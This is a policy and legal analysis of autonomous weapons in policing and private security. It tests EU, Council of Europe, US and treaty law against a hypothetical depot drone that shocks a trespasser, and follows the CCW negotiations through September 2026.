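Companies that sell remotely controlled weapons have reasons to automate them. Skilled pilots are expensive. Campus Guardian Angel had five pilots in May 2026 but hopes to serve thousands of schools, and its system depends on a link to pilots more than 1,000 miles from Florida. Software that flew several drones towards an attacker would let one pilot cover more schools, and software that recognised a gun would save time. The Skunk's makers were already advertising in 2014 that one operator could control many drones.

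According to Human Rights Watch, governments and companies sell video systems that they claim can identify weapons, and some American schools have bought cameras with this kind of software. A school could in principle connect the cameras to the drones, so that the software launched them without a teacher pressing a button. The system would still be machine-assisted if a pilot decided whether to spray, but it would be autonomous if the drones also chose the target and released the gel. An autonomous system that mistook an umbrella for a rifle could hurt a pupil before any adult had looked at the screen.

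Heyns said in 2015 that some systems could already release tear gas without human intervention, so whether police weapons use force autonomously is probably more a matter of choice than of engineering. Older devices, such as the mines around the Turkish station, already injure people without anyone deciding to at that moment. But mines do not distinguish targets from other people, which the makers of an autonomous police weapon would promise it could do.

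As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any police force or private company uses a robot or drone that selects people and applies force to them by itself. This finding is strongest for places like San Francisco, where police must publish what they own and how they use it. It is weaker for countries whose police keep their equipment secret, and weakest for private buyers, such as the mining company that ordered 25 armed drones in 2014 without having to give its name.

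## Laws that reach police and private security machines

No police force or company is known to use an autonomous robot or drone against people, but a manufacturer could offer one at any time. Suppose a drone waits in a box inside the fence of a depot in an EU city. One night its cameras detect an unarmed man who has climbed over the fence to take a short cut. The drone flies to him and plays a recorded order to leave, which he does not understand. When he stays where he is, it fires two darts that give him an electric shock. Software has made every decision since a person switched the system on that evening.

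In the first version of the case, the city's police own the drone and use it to guard a city depot. In the second, a guard company owns it and uses it to protect a private warehouse. Very few lawmakers have written rules for such machines, so the laws that apply are mostly those on products, personal data, aircraft, man-traps and exports.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by the danger of their uses. It bans a few practices, and imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems and light duties or none on the rest.

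The Act's bans cover practices such as social scoring, and they stop police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as an imminent threat to life. They do not cover the use of force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but it adds no ban on weapons.

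The drone could still be a high-risk system under Article 6 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that comes under certain EU product laws and needs an outside inspection. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on the list in the Act's third annex.

The AI Act's *Annex III* covers eight areas, including law enforcement. The law enforcement uses it lists are assessing the risk that someone will become a victim of crime, detecting lies, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people during an investigation. No entry in any area mentions weapons or force. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive. The Commission can add uses by a delegated act,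 a kind of secondary legislation, so it could list armed police machines without a new law.

The list covers little of the drone's work, as the Commission's examples show. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, an official guide, puts software that detects weapons, running, raised arms or a fighting stance outside the law enforcement category, along with a drone or robot that looks for armed people at a crime scene. The depot drone needs little more than this to choose its target, but none of these examples involves a machine that acts on what it detects.

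A lawyer for the man in the depot could argue for a wider reading. One listed use is assessing "the risk of a natural person offending", and software that treats a trespasser as a likely thief arguably does that. The European Commission's examples of this use are risk scores for suspects and convicts, which makes the argument difficult. But its guidelines are a draft, and it accepts that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The argument would help only against the police, because this entry covers law enforcement authorities and those working on their behalf. A company doing work the police had contracted out would be covered, but not one guarding a warehouse for its owner or one the city hired simply to guard city property.

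Extra features or uses could put either drone on the list. If it compared the man's face with a database to identify him, it would be a biometric identification system. If it tried to read anger in his face, it would be an emotion recognition system. If a border agency used it to detect people crossing, it would fall under the migration heading. Oddly, a drone that only identifies the man is high-risk, while one that shocks him without knowing who he is may not be.

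The classification also does not depend on whether a person approves each shot because, according to the Commission, human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The Act therefore has no special category for autonomous force. A remotely operated version of the drone that used the same software to find people would be classified the same way.

### What high-risk status would require

High-risk status would not ban the drone, but its maker would have to manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The last duty matters most to the man in the depot, and it has limits. A supervisor who watches several drones and can press a stop button provides a form of oversight without deciding that this man should receive a shock. In *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024) make a similar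 criticism of the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. They point out that a weapon could let people intervene after a malfunction without requiring their approval before it kills.

The European Union has also postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 as in the original Act, and to products from 2 August 2028.

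If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties begin, it may go on selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities but has no end date for those sold to private buyers. So even if the guard company's drone did identify faces, the company could keep buying an unchanged 2027 model into the 2030s without the Act's high-risk duties applying to it.

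Enforcement falls mainly to authorities in the user's own country. Each member state sets the penalties and decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies. Under the 2026 amendments, national bodies that protect fundamental rights may go through the supervising authority to obtain the documentation the Act requires, but there would be very little of it for a drone outside the high-risk category.

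### Product and aviation law

The other way to become high-risk is through product safety law, which mostly excludes weapons. The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes "weapons, including firearms" (European Union), as did the directive it replaces. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

This exclusion has become more important because the 2026 amendments moved AI in machinery almost entirely out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that regulation by August 2028, and the maker of an unarmed patrol robot will have to meet them. If the maker fits the robot with an electric-shock weapon, it can argue that the robot is now a weapon and that the requirements no longer apply. The Commission or a court might answer that only the weapon is exempt, not the robot carrying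 it. The EU's firearms law would often not apply either, because it covers barrelled weapons that fire by combustion, and many electric-shock weapons launch their darts with compressed gas.

Aviation law treats drones owned by the police and by private security firms differently. According to the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, the EU's main aviation safety regulation does not apply to aircraft while they carry out police, customs, border control or similar work for a public authority. The exemption extends to operators acting on the authority's behalf, so it would also cover a contractor flying a drone for the police.

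Member states can regulate these flights themselves. Croatia has an ordinance on operators and maintenance for ordinary aircraft on state duties, but no regulation for state aircraft that fall outside the EU regulation altogether, according to the *State Aircraft* page of its aviation authority, CCAA.

The guard company gets no exemption from EU drone rules. These let small drones fly without prior approval only if, among other things, they drop nothing in flight, so a drone that fires darts would probably need authorisation from the national aviation authority. The authority could refuse, which gives the man in the private warehouse a protection he lacks in the police depot. But aviation officials mainly ask whether a drone might crash or fall on someone, and they have no particular expertise in whether it should shoot a trespasser.

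### When the police say "national security"

The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the activity (*Article 2*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). *Recital 24*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that this exclusion covers private as well as public bodies. One reason it gives is that defence is subject to public international law, which the lawmakers considered the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

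That reasoning works for armies, which must follow international humanitarian law (IHL), but not for a domestic security service, which usually operates outside armed conflict.

The Act covers policing, so the police drone is within its scope, although it may not be on the high-risk list. But police forces also do counter-terrorism work, which can be relabelled as national security. The same recital, reprinted by the consultancy DATUREX, provides that a system sold for law enforcement falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security.

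The Commission's draft guidelines narrow this loophole. A maker must treat a system intended for both police and intelligence services as high-risk if the police use is on the list, even though the intelligence service has no duties as a user. An intelligence agency that does ordinary police work must follow the law enforcement rules. These limits help only with listed uses, and the depot drone's use is probably not on the list.

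The AI Act's exception for national security resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for policing, because both depend on a purpose that the government is the first to describe. But the convention also limits the types and quantities of chemicals, and the AI Act sets no equivalent limit on armed drones.

### Data protection law comes closer to a ban

Two EU data protection laws of 2016 apply more directly to the drone. The Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the police, requires member states to prohibit decisions that rely solely on automated processing of personal data and significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar rule for companies, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law. The 2026 amendments to the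 AI Act leave both laws in place.

In *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States*, a study of police use of autonomous weapons, Akkuş (2022) lists freedom from fully automated decisions among the rights that states would have to respect.

The depot drone seems to fit the prohibition well. It films the man, decides from the footage that he is an intruder, and fires. An electric shock clearly affects him significantly. He has no contract with the guard company, and climbing past a warning sign is not explicit consent. Unless a statute authorises the practice, both versions of the drone look unlawful.

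This argument has weaknesses. A drone that reacts to body heat and records nothing might not process data about an identifiable person, so a maker could try to design around the rule. A parliament could also authorise the drones. The rule developed around decisions that an official can correct afterwards. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied it to credit scores, but a bank can reconsider a loan, while a shock cannot be undone. A court might therefore be reluctant to extend the rule to autonomous force. Still, its wording is broad enough, and a national data protection authority could act before anyone was hurt.

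### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and includes the European Court of Human Rights. The Council opened the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature on 5 September 2024. States outside Europe can also join this treaty.

The convention applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so a state that has joined must apply it to the police drone. Among other things, the state must ensure adequate oversight, provide a way to complain and assess the system's effects on human rights. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though it may conclude that none do.

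The duty is looser for other private actors. Each state must address the risks they create, but it may either apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". One state could therefore hold the guard company to the same rules as the police, while another relied on existing criminal law.

The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although they must still respect human rights law in those activities. Supervision is light. States report to a conference of the parties, and the treaty creates no court to hear individuals' complaints.

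If his own state has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, he could still take it to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the courts at home. That older treaty is the strictest law in the police version of the case, because it requires any use of force to be necessary against this particular man. He threatened nobody, so he would very probably win.

He would have an argument in the private version too. Gomes Beirão and Wouters describe the state's duty to protect life, which includes making laws that protect people from foreseeable threats and set out precisely when anyone may use lethal force. If the man had died of the shock in a country with no rules on armed security machines, his family could claim that the state had failed in this duty. The duty is vague about what these laws must contain, and a government could reply that murder and assault were already crimes.

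Police law also assumes that the official who uses force is a trained person. Akkuş asks how a state could meet its duty to train officers in ethics and in alternatives to force if a machine decides whether to use it. He accepts that a machine would satisfy the duty to choose a suitable weapon if it could tell a bomber from a bystander as well as a person can, but he concludes that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement.

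Other international texts on AI in policing are only guidance. Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. A police force could argue that giving someone an electric shock is not a life-and-death decision. A 2023 toolkit from Interpol and a UN crime research institute applies more directly. It advises police to leave the final say on decisions that affect people to humans, and generally advises against systems that act without human supervision. A force that bought the depot drone would be ignoring the advice of its own international organisation, but would face no legal consequences for doing so.

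### American drone laws

If the depot were in the United States, the answer would depend largely on what the drone carries and where it flies. A 2018 federal law forbids operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The law uses the criminal code's definition of a dangerous weapon, which is one that can readily cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers call electric-shock weapons non-lethal, but people have died after police used them, so the FAA would have good grounds for applying the law. The law would not apply to a wheeled robot with the same weapon.

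State laws differ more sharply. A 2015 North Dakota statute bars police from authorising the use of a drone "armed with any lethal weapons". The original bill would have covered less-lethal weapons too, but legislators narrowed it after police lobbying, so the law may still allow the police version of the depot drone. In 2016 Vermont made it a crime for anyone, including a guard company, to arm a drone with a dangerous or deadly weapon or to "fire a projectile from a drone". Electric-shock darts are projectiles in the ordinary sense, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that they could kill.

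Both statutes treat remotely piloted and autonomous drones alike. This makes the laws easier to enforce than a rule on human control, since a prosecutor can see a weapon but may have trouble proving what the software decided. However, Vermont's ban also covers a carefully piloted armed drone sent to stop a school shooting. City rules can leave the same gap as North Dakota's law. San Francisco's policy bars the use of ground robots as a "deadly force option", but electric-shock weapons are usually classed as less than deadly, so the policy may still allow robots to carry them.

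American police must also obey the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable seizures. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989) the Supreme Court held that judges should assess force from the viewpoint of a "reasonable officer on the scene". No officer was on the scene at the depot, so a court could ask what a reasonable officer would have done in the drone's place. That officer would probably not have shocked a silent trespasser ten seconds after speaking to him. The court could instead examine the decision to deploy the drone. In either case, the man could sue the city for damages. He generally could not use the Fourth Amendment against a private guard company, because the amendment restrains the government.

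### Guards, man-traps and electric fences

Private guards in most countries have roughly the same powers as other citizens. They may defend themselves or others and sometimes hold a suspect until the police arrive. They may not hurt someone merely for trespassing, although many legal systems allow reasonable force to remove a trespasser who refuses to leave. Self-defence cannot justify force by the drone, because it has no life to defend, and nobody else in the depot was in danger.

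Courts have dealt before with owners who set up devices to shoot intruders. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple responded to break-ins at an empty farmhouse by rigging a shotgun to fire when someone opened the bedroom door. It badly wounded Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars. The state's supreme court upheld a jury's award of $30,000 to him, on the principle that an owner may not do through a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person. The principle applies easily to software, so a security company may not use a drone to shock someone whom a human guard could not lawfully shock.

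Since 1827, English law has made it a crime to set a spring gun, man-trap or similar device with intent to kill or seriously injure a trespasser. The law exempts traps set inside a house at night to protect the home.

The guard company has a stronger defense than the Brineys did, because its weapon is meant to cause pain but not serious injury. Electric fences work the same way and are lawful in many places. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft from 1962, permits a protective device if it creates no substantial risk of death or serious injury, if using it is reasonable, and if such devices are customary or the owner takes care to warn intruders. The company could warn them with signs in several languages.

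But a fence shocks only a person who touches it, and he can step back. The drone approaches a person and shocks him if he does not obey a recording, although he may be deaf, drunk or looking for the way out. The darts also make people fall, and a fall onto concrete can cause a serious head injury, so a court might doubt that the risk is low enough. The outcome would depend largely on the local law and the injury. Prosecutors might not take a case in which the victim suffered only pain.

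Weapons law can settle the question earlier. In Britain, electric-shock weapons are prohibited weapons, and the guard company would need special government permission to possess one, whereas police officers carry them routinely. Private owners therefore face a stricter rule than the police, the opposite of their position in human rights law. In many American states, an ordinary adult can buy an electric-shock weapon, so the company would need to look mainly at drone and licensing laws.

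Licensing usually covers guards and their employers. An authority can require a guard to pass a background check and a course on the use of force, and can revoke the licence after an assault. A drone holds no such licence, but the authority could still act against the company if national law gives it power over equipment. It could also make the company's licence conditional on a qualified person approving every use of force. That would be a simple reform and would not need a treaty.

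### Voluntary codes for security companies

The *Montreux Document* (2008), which came from a Swiss and ICRC initiative, sets out states' existing legal duties concerning private military and security companies in armed conflict, along with good practices such as licensing them. It is not binding and mainly concerns war, so it would not help a man facing a security company's machine in a warehouse in peacetime.

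The *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2010) applies more directly to the depot drone, because companies themselves promise to follow it. Their staff must take all reasonable steps to avoid force, and any force they use must be strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat. The firearms rule resembles the one for police. A member company that installed the drone would break its promise, because force against a lost pedestrian was unnecessary.

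The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers applies to work in "complex environments", places where unrest or disaster has weakened the state and the rule of law, so it does not cover a warehouse in a stable city. Membership is voluntary, and the Geneva association that oversees the Code can suspend or expel a company but cannot fine it or close it down. Most of the pressure to follow the Code comes from clients. Some governments require the companies they hire to be members, and an insurer or warehouse owner could require the same of companies that use armed machines anywhere.

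### Controls on trade

Trade law could stop a machine before it reaches a user. Since 2006 the EU has controlled exports of equipment that people might use for torture, and the current regulation dates from 2019. It bans trade in goods with no practical use except execution or torture, such as electric-shock belts for prisoners. Exporters need a licence for the other goods it covers, and national officials must refuse the licence if they have reasonable grounds to believe that police or others in the destination country might use the goods for torture or similar ill-treatment.

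The licensing list covers electric-shock weapons, but its 2019 wording was meant mainly for hand-held devices. One entry covers portable weapons that shock one person at a time, including dart guns. Another covers fixed or mountable weapons that can shock several people over a wide area. The depot drone's weapon is mounted but shocks one person at a time, so it does not fully match either entry. A customs lawyer would probably still classify the drone's dart gun as portable, because a person can carry it. The Commission can also amend the list without new legislation.

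These controls apply whether a person or a program fires the weapon, but only to trade with countries outside the EU. A French company may need a licence to sell the drone to a police force in Asia, but the regulation would not affect a sale to the police in Lyon or a guard company in Milan. Officials in the exporting country decide whether to grant the licence, so at least the buyer's government does not have the only say.

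The EU, Argentina and Mongolia launched an alliance in 2017 to spread such controls, and the UN General Assembly took up the idea of common international standards in 2019. In 2023 Alice Edwards, the UN special rapporteur on torture, published lists of equipment that she thought states should ban or control, and called for a treaty. The treaty would bring in exporters that now have no such controls. It could also require a licence for any weapon that fires at people without an operator, however mild its effects, but only if negotiators agreed to control weapons for their autonomy as well as for the injuries they cause. A treaty limited to cross-border trade would still not cover a police force that bought its drones from a factory in its own country.

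## Negotiating autonomy rules, 2023 to November 2026

A treaty on autonomous weapons could settle many of the questions that product, data protection and drone laws leave open about machines like the depot drone. Governments are drafting the rules mainly in the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2023 the convention's parties told the group to write the elements of an "instrument", which could be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary principles.

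Two conditions in the mandate matter for police. The group had to work within the convention's objectives and purpose, and it had to reach consensus among all 128 parties. From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected possible points of agreement in a "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on.

### What the December 2025 draft covered

*Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025 from the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the type of target in advance, or if people use it only to damage objects or cause injury.

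The provision on injury addresses a problem Christof Heyns warned about in 2014: the word "lethal" would leave out the machines police were most likely to buy. The word is still in the title, but a drone that finds a trespasser, selects him and fires electric-shock darts would match the description.

The draft rules would not have covered police use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. The definition begins "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", in square brackets because diplomats had not agreed on those words. The convention does not apply to riots or other violence short of armed conflict. Deleting the bracketed words would have changed little, because almost every rule that follows is based on international humanitarian law (IHL). The draft prohibits systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with IHL, and it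 requires users to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. It does not mention human rights law or law enforcement.

Under the paragraph most likely to affect police, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL". Factories make most weapons in peacetime, so this rule could hardly have applied only in war. But an army might use the depot drone in compliance with IHL, against enemy soldiers on empty ground at an active front, so the rule would not have stopped a factory from making it for the police.

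The draft called for human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL", which implies that other law, such as human rights law, may matter too. Critics wanted much more than this implicit reference. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, had already found "critical gaps" on ethics and human rights in an earlier version in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), and it expected the consensus procedure to weaken the draft further.

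### What changed in September 2026

The group began its last session on 31 August 2026 with a revised draft and about thirty hours of meeting time. It officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September, but delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday. The chair had stopped the clock on Friday afternoon, a custom that lets diplomats overrun a deadline.

Delegates spent much of the week on paragraph 35, which required states to use the weapons in accordance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL". The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the dispute on 1 September. Israel asked the chair to delete everything except the reference to IHL, because the broader wording risked "importing obligations from other legal regimes". The United States proposed referring to the rules of international law applicable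 in armed conflict. Canada supported this wording, and Britain said it could accept it.

Panama, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Norway and Colombia preferred the broader wording. Bangladesh named human rights obligations, state responsibility and international criminal law among the rules that might apply. Norway thought the American wording meant much the same, since it would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

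The group chose narrower language, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes as a move from all international law to IHL alone. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presented the report to diplomats a week later and described the requirement on human control differently, as serving compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict".

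The difference could matter for police work in wartime. An army that puts an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint or a prison fence is within the convention's scope, and human rights law governs much of what its guards may do there. On Norway's reading, the American wording would leave that law applicable. None of the versions would have made a difference for police in a country at peace. Panama, on the losing side, was also arguing about war when it defended the broad wording on the ground that IHL is not the only law that applies in armed conflict.

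The paragraph on manufacture was deleted. On 3 September the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had, according to the UN transcript. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons would be diverted to other users. The deletion was a loss for anyone hoping to affect the police market, although the draft paragraph would not have stopped the depot drone.

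Human Rights Watch says the final report also dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States.

In one respect, the result is better for a future rule on police machines. The group did not adopt some delegations' proposals to define the weapons by the purpose they were designed for or by their primary function. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair said that what matters is what a system is "capable of doing". The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind.

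If a ban depended on what a weapon can do, a manufacturer could not escape it by advertising an electric-shock drone as a crowd-control product. Delegations had also discussed adding the words "with lethal force" to the definition. Japan supported the addition because the definition, read with the provision on injury, would still cover systems that do not kill. But if a future treaty refers to lethal force, the maker of a pepper-gel drone will probably argue that pepper gel cannot kill.

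The report is not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and repeated its view that the group's work should not be a step towards a treaty.

### A ban on machines that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to target people. This ban would reach further into policing than anything in the draft. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it did not include such a ban.

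It proposed prohibiting states "in all circumstances" from developing and using systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would also cover systems whose target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the machine treats as a target, represents a person. It would apply to systems "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not buy a machine for destroying tanks and then set it to look for soldiers.

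The ICRC's main reason is that it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a serious risk to civilians, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender. It also warned that these weapons, if developed, may spread to law enforcement, where their use would probably violate human rights law, and to criminals and terrorists.

The ICRC also wanted to restore a restriction, present in some form in earlier drafts, that limited targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A weapon that may attack only these objects could not lawfully target people, so the restriction would have produced part of the same result in war without mentioning people.

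The words "in all circumstances" would not by themselves settle whether the proposed ban binds police. The December draft uses the same phrase in a rule whose standard is IHL. The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons also forbids attacks on civilians with them "in all circumstances", but it applies only in armed conflict. In 1995, when Austria wanted the laser protocol to cover peacetime, it proposed saying so explicitly. If the ICRC's paragraph went into a protocol with the CCW's usual scope, a government could argue that the ban on use did not apply outside armed conflict.

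The ban on development would be harder to confine to armed conflict. Engineers mostly design weapons in peacetime, and a machine designed to select people falls within the ICRC's wording whether an army or a police department buys it first. The proposal would therefore affect the police mainly by preventing companies from making such machines.

Amnesty International has argued that a ban on autonomous systems that target people would in effect end autonomous force in policing. Police use force almost entirely against people, so the argument is sound, but only if the ban binds police and covers weapons that injure as well as weapons that kill. Police could still use autonomous systems against cars or hostile drones, and the ban would not affect remotely piloted weapons such as the drones in Florida's schools.

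Human Rights Watch wants a single treaty to cover both war and policing. Its reports found that autonomous weapons would violate people's rights in both settings, and police could buy the same weapons that armies use.

It did not press the point at the final session. On 1 September Bonnie Docherty told delegates that the prohibitions should cover systems that target people and that the text should refer to human rights law, but that these changes "can wait for negotiations" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). She urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one. This was a reasonable tactic when the draft was under attack, but it left no prominent advocate asking for the text to cover policing, and the draft became weaker anyway.

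According to the United Nations transcript, two participants asked for a ban on anti-personnel systems when the session opened. Sri Lanka wanted an explicit and unconditional ban, and the Holy See wanted one for ethical reasons that went beyond compliance with IHL. Neither mentioned police. No state appears to have asked the group to cover policing during that last session, though Bangladesh came closest by referring to human rights obligations. Campaigners did raise policing. After the March session, Varella (2026) wrote in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that AI was already harming people in border control and policing as well as in war.

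### The case for a text limited to war

Governments that prefer an IHL-only text have rarely had to defend leaving out policing, because hardly anyone has challenged the omission. Their reasons have to be inferred from what they say about the forum.

The most obvious is the mandate. Britain told the group that the CCW "anchors our discussions in the law applicable to armed conflicts" and brings together the necessary diplomatic, military, legal and technical expertise. Draft articles "on the basis of" IHL, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, had sponsors including Australia, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and South Korea. These governments sent specialists in the law of war to Geneva, few of whom know much about arrests or prison riots.

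A new protocol can set its own scope, so the harder problem is reaching consensus on a wider one. A handful of governments removed the paragraph on manufacture and cut back the reference to international law, although most delegations would have kept both. A proposal to regulate their police would give the same governments a stronger reason to object and bring in interior ministries that have so far ignored the talks.

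Many states also regard policing as a domestic matter. Russia made this argument in the 2021 dispute over sedative gases and might well make it again about police robots, although it has already accepted limits on police chemicals.

A better argument for keeping policing out is based on the standard of human control. In September, Singapore objected to wording that would require people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. Israel added that people can exercise judgement beforehand, when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to switch it on. In March, the United States had gone further and proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella.

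These positions make some sense for a warship under attack. Applied to policing a city, they would let an officer who programmed a drone in the morning claim that he had exercised enough judgement over each shock it gave that night. The law on police use of force requires much more than that, as Heyns and Maya Brehm argued. If states simply extended the military text to police, a government could cite it as the agreed standard and ask courts to accept less human control than they require today. So anyone who wants the text to cover police should also want a separate, stricter rule for them.

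### Three ways to draft a ban

If states eventually agree to ban autonomous weapons that target people, the ban's effect on the depot drone would depend on which older weapons treaty they copied.

The simplest model is a ban on use in war, like the 1899 declaration on expanding bullets. The police and the guard company could go on using the drone against trespassers, in peacetime and probably also during a civil war, as long as they stayed out of the fighting. An army that used the drone against enemy soldiers would break the treaty. Factories could keep making the drones for police, and soldiers could then obtain them as easily as they now obtain tear gas grenades. The ban might still influence police indirectly, as the laser protocol has, but police who ignored this influence would not break the treaty.

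A treaty could instead ban autonomous weapons in all circumstances and list exceptions, as the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) does for chemical weapons. The drone would then be illegal for the police from the day the treaty took effect unless an exception covered it, so the debate would be about which exceptions to allow. Some would be easy to justify, such as keeping a few systems for training or for developing countermeasures, which the December draft allowed. Police would have little need for an exception, because remotely operated robots are not autonomous weapons, and neither are Heyns's linked sniper rifles. The hard case is the machine Heyns describes that shoots a hostage-taker when it recognises his face.

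The danger is that negotiators would write "law enforcement" into the list without defining it, as the CWC's negotiators did in 1992. That could leave people worse off than if the treaty didn't mention law enforcement, since a government defending its drone in court could point to a treaty that expressly permitted it. A bad exception would also be hard to fix. CWC members were able to narrow theirs by a vote in 2021, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection there would have stopped them.

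States could instead ban both development and transfer, whereas the laser protocol bans transfer but not development. The effect would depend on which weapons the ban covered. A ban on developing systems that cannot comply with IHL, along the lines of the December draft, would still allow the depot drone to be sold. If the ban covered systems designed to target people, companies in the member states could not lawfully develop the drone for anyone, and the ban on transfer would stop them from exporting it.

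But a ban on making a weapon does not cover every way of getting one. The Dallas police improvised theirs from a robot they already owned. If a police force made a remotely piloted drone autonomous with new software, its lawyers would say that this was a software update and that nobody had developed a weapon. The force could also buy an autonomous weapon from a country outside the treaty. Unless the treaty also banned use, it would not prohibit police from using the weapon once they had it.

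The ICRC's wording bans both development and use, which deals with the software update, but it does not mention transfer. To cover the depot drone fully, a treaty would need to ban development, use and transfer, include weapons meant only to injure, and state that it applies in peacetime. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has most of this structure. Its parties promise never "under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and the promise binds their police and border guards as well as their armies. Governments negotiated that treaty outside the CCW, after talks within the CCW had produced only partial restrictions on mines. Russia, China and the United States have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

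### The General Assembly and the Human Rights Council

Austria and other supporters of a treaty have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. Under a 2024 resolution, states held informal consultations in New York in May 2025. All UN members could take part, including those outside the CCW, and the discussion was not limited to IHL. The speakers included the UN human rights office, Amnesty International, Mexico, Costa Rica, Guatemala and the Philippines, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

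The UN General Assembly's resolutions have stayed closer to the law of war. The 2025 resolution reaffirms that states must not use any weapon, including an autonomous one, that cannot comply with IHL. It expresses concern that autonomous weapons may spread to non-state actors and "unauthorized recipients", a phrase that might cover an unlicensed security firm but is unlikely to cover a police force. It also welcomes the work of the CCW group. Isabelle Jones, of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, reported that 156 states voted for the resolution. In October 2026, 163 states supported the next one.

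Judging by these numbers, the Assembly could start treaty negotiations if its members wished. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after talks that required consensus had failed. The main objection is that a treaty without the leading military powers would not restrain the armies that matter most. The Netherlands made this case in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, its briefing for the New York consultations, stressing that all the major military powers belong to the CCW. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa have warned against moving the talks or splitting them between forums, although South Africa wants a treaty.

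The objection is weaker for policing. A treaty that stopped police in a hundred countries from using autonomous weapons would protect people there whether or not Russia joined. It would still matter if the United States and China stayed out, because their companies make many of the drones and robots that police buy.

The Human Rights Council, where Heyns first raised the alarm in 2013, has so far also approached the subject from the military side, though it seems a natural place to discuss police use, which the CCW leaves out. In October 2022 it asked its advisory committee to study the human rights implications of new technologies "in the military domain", wording that leaves out the police. The Council can only make recommendations, so states would still have to negotiate any treaty on police machines elsewhere.

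### Two more years

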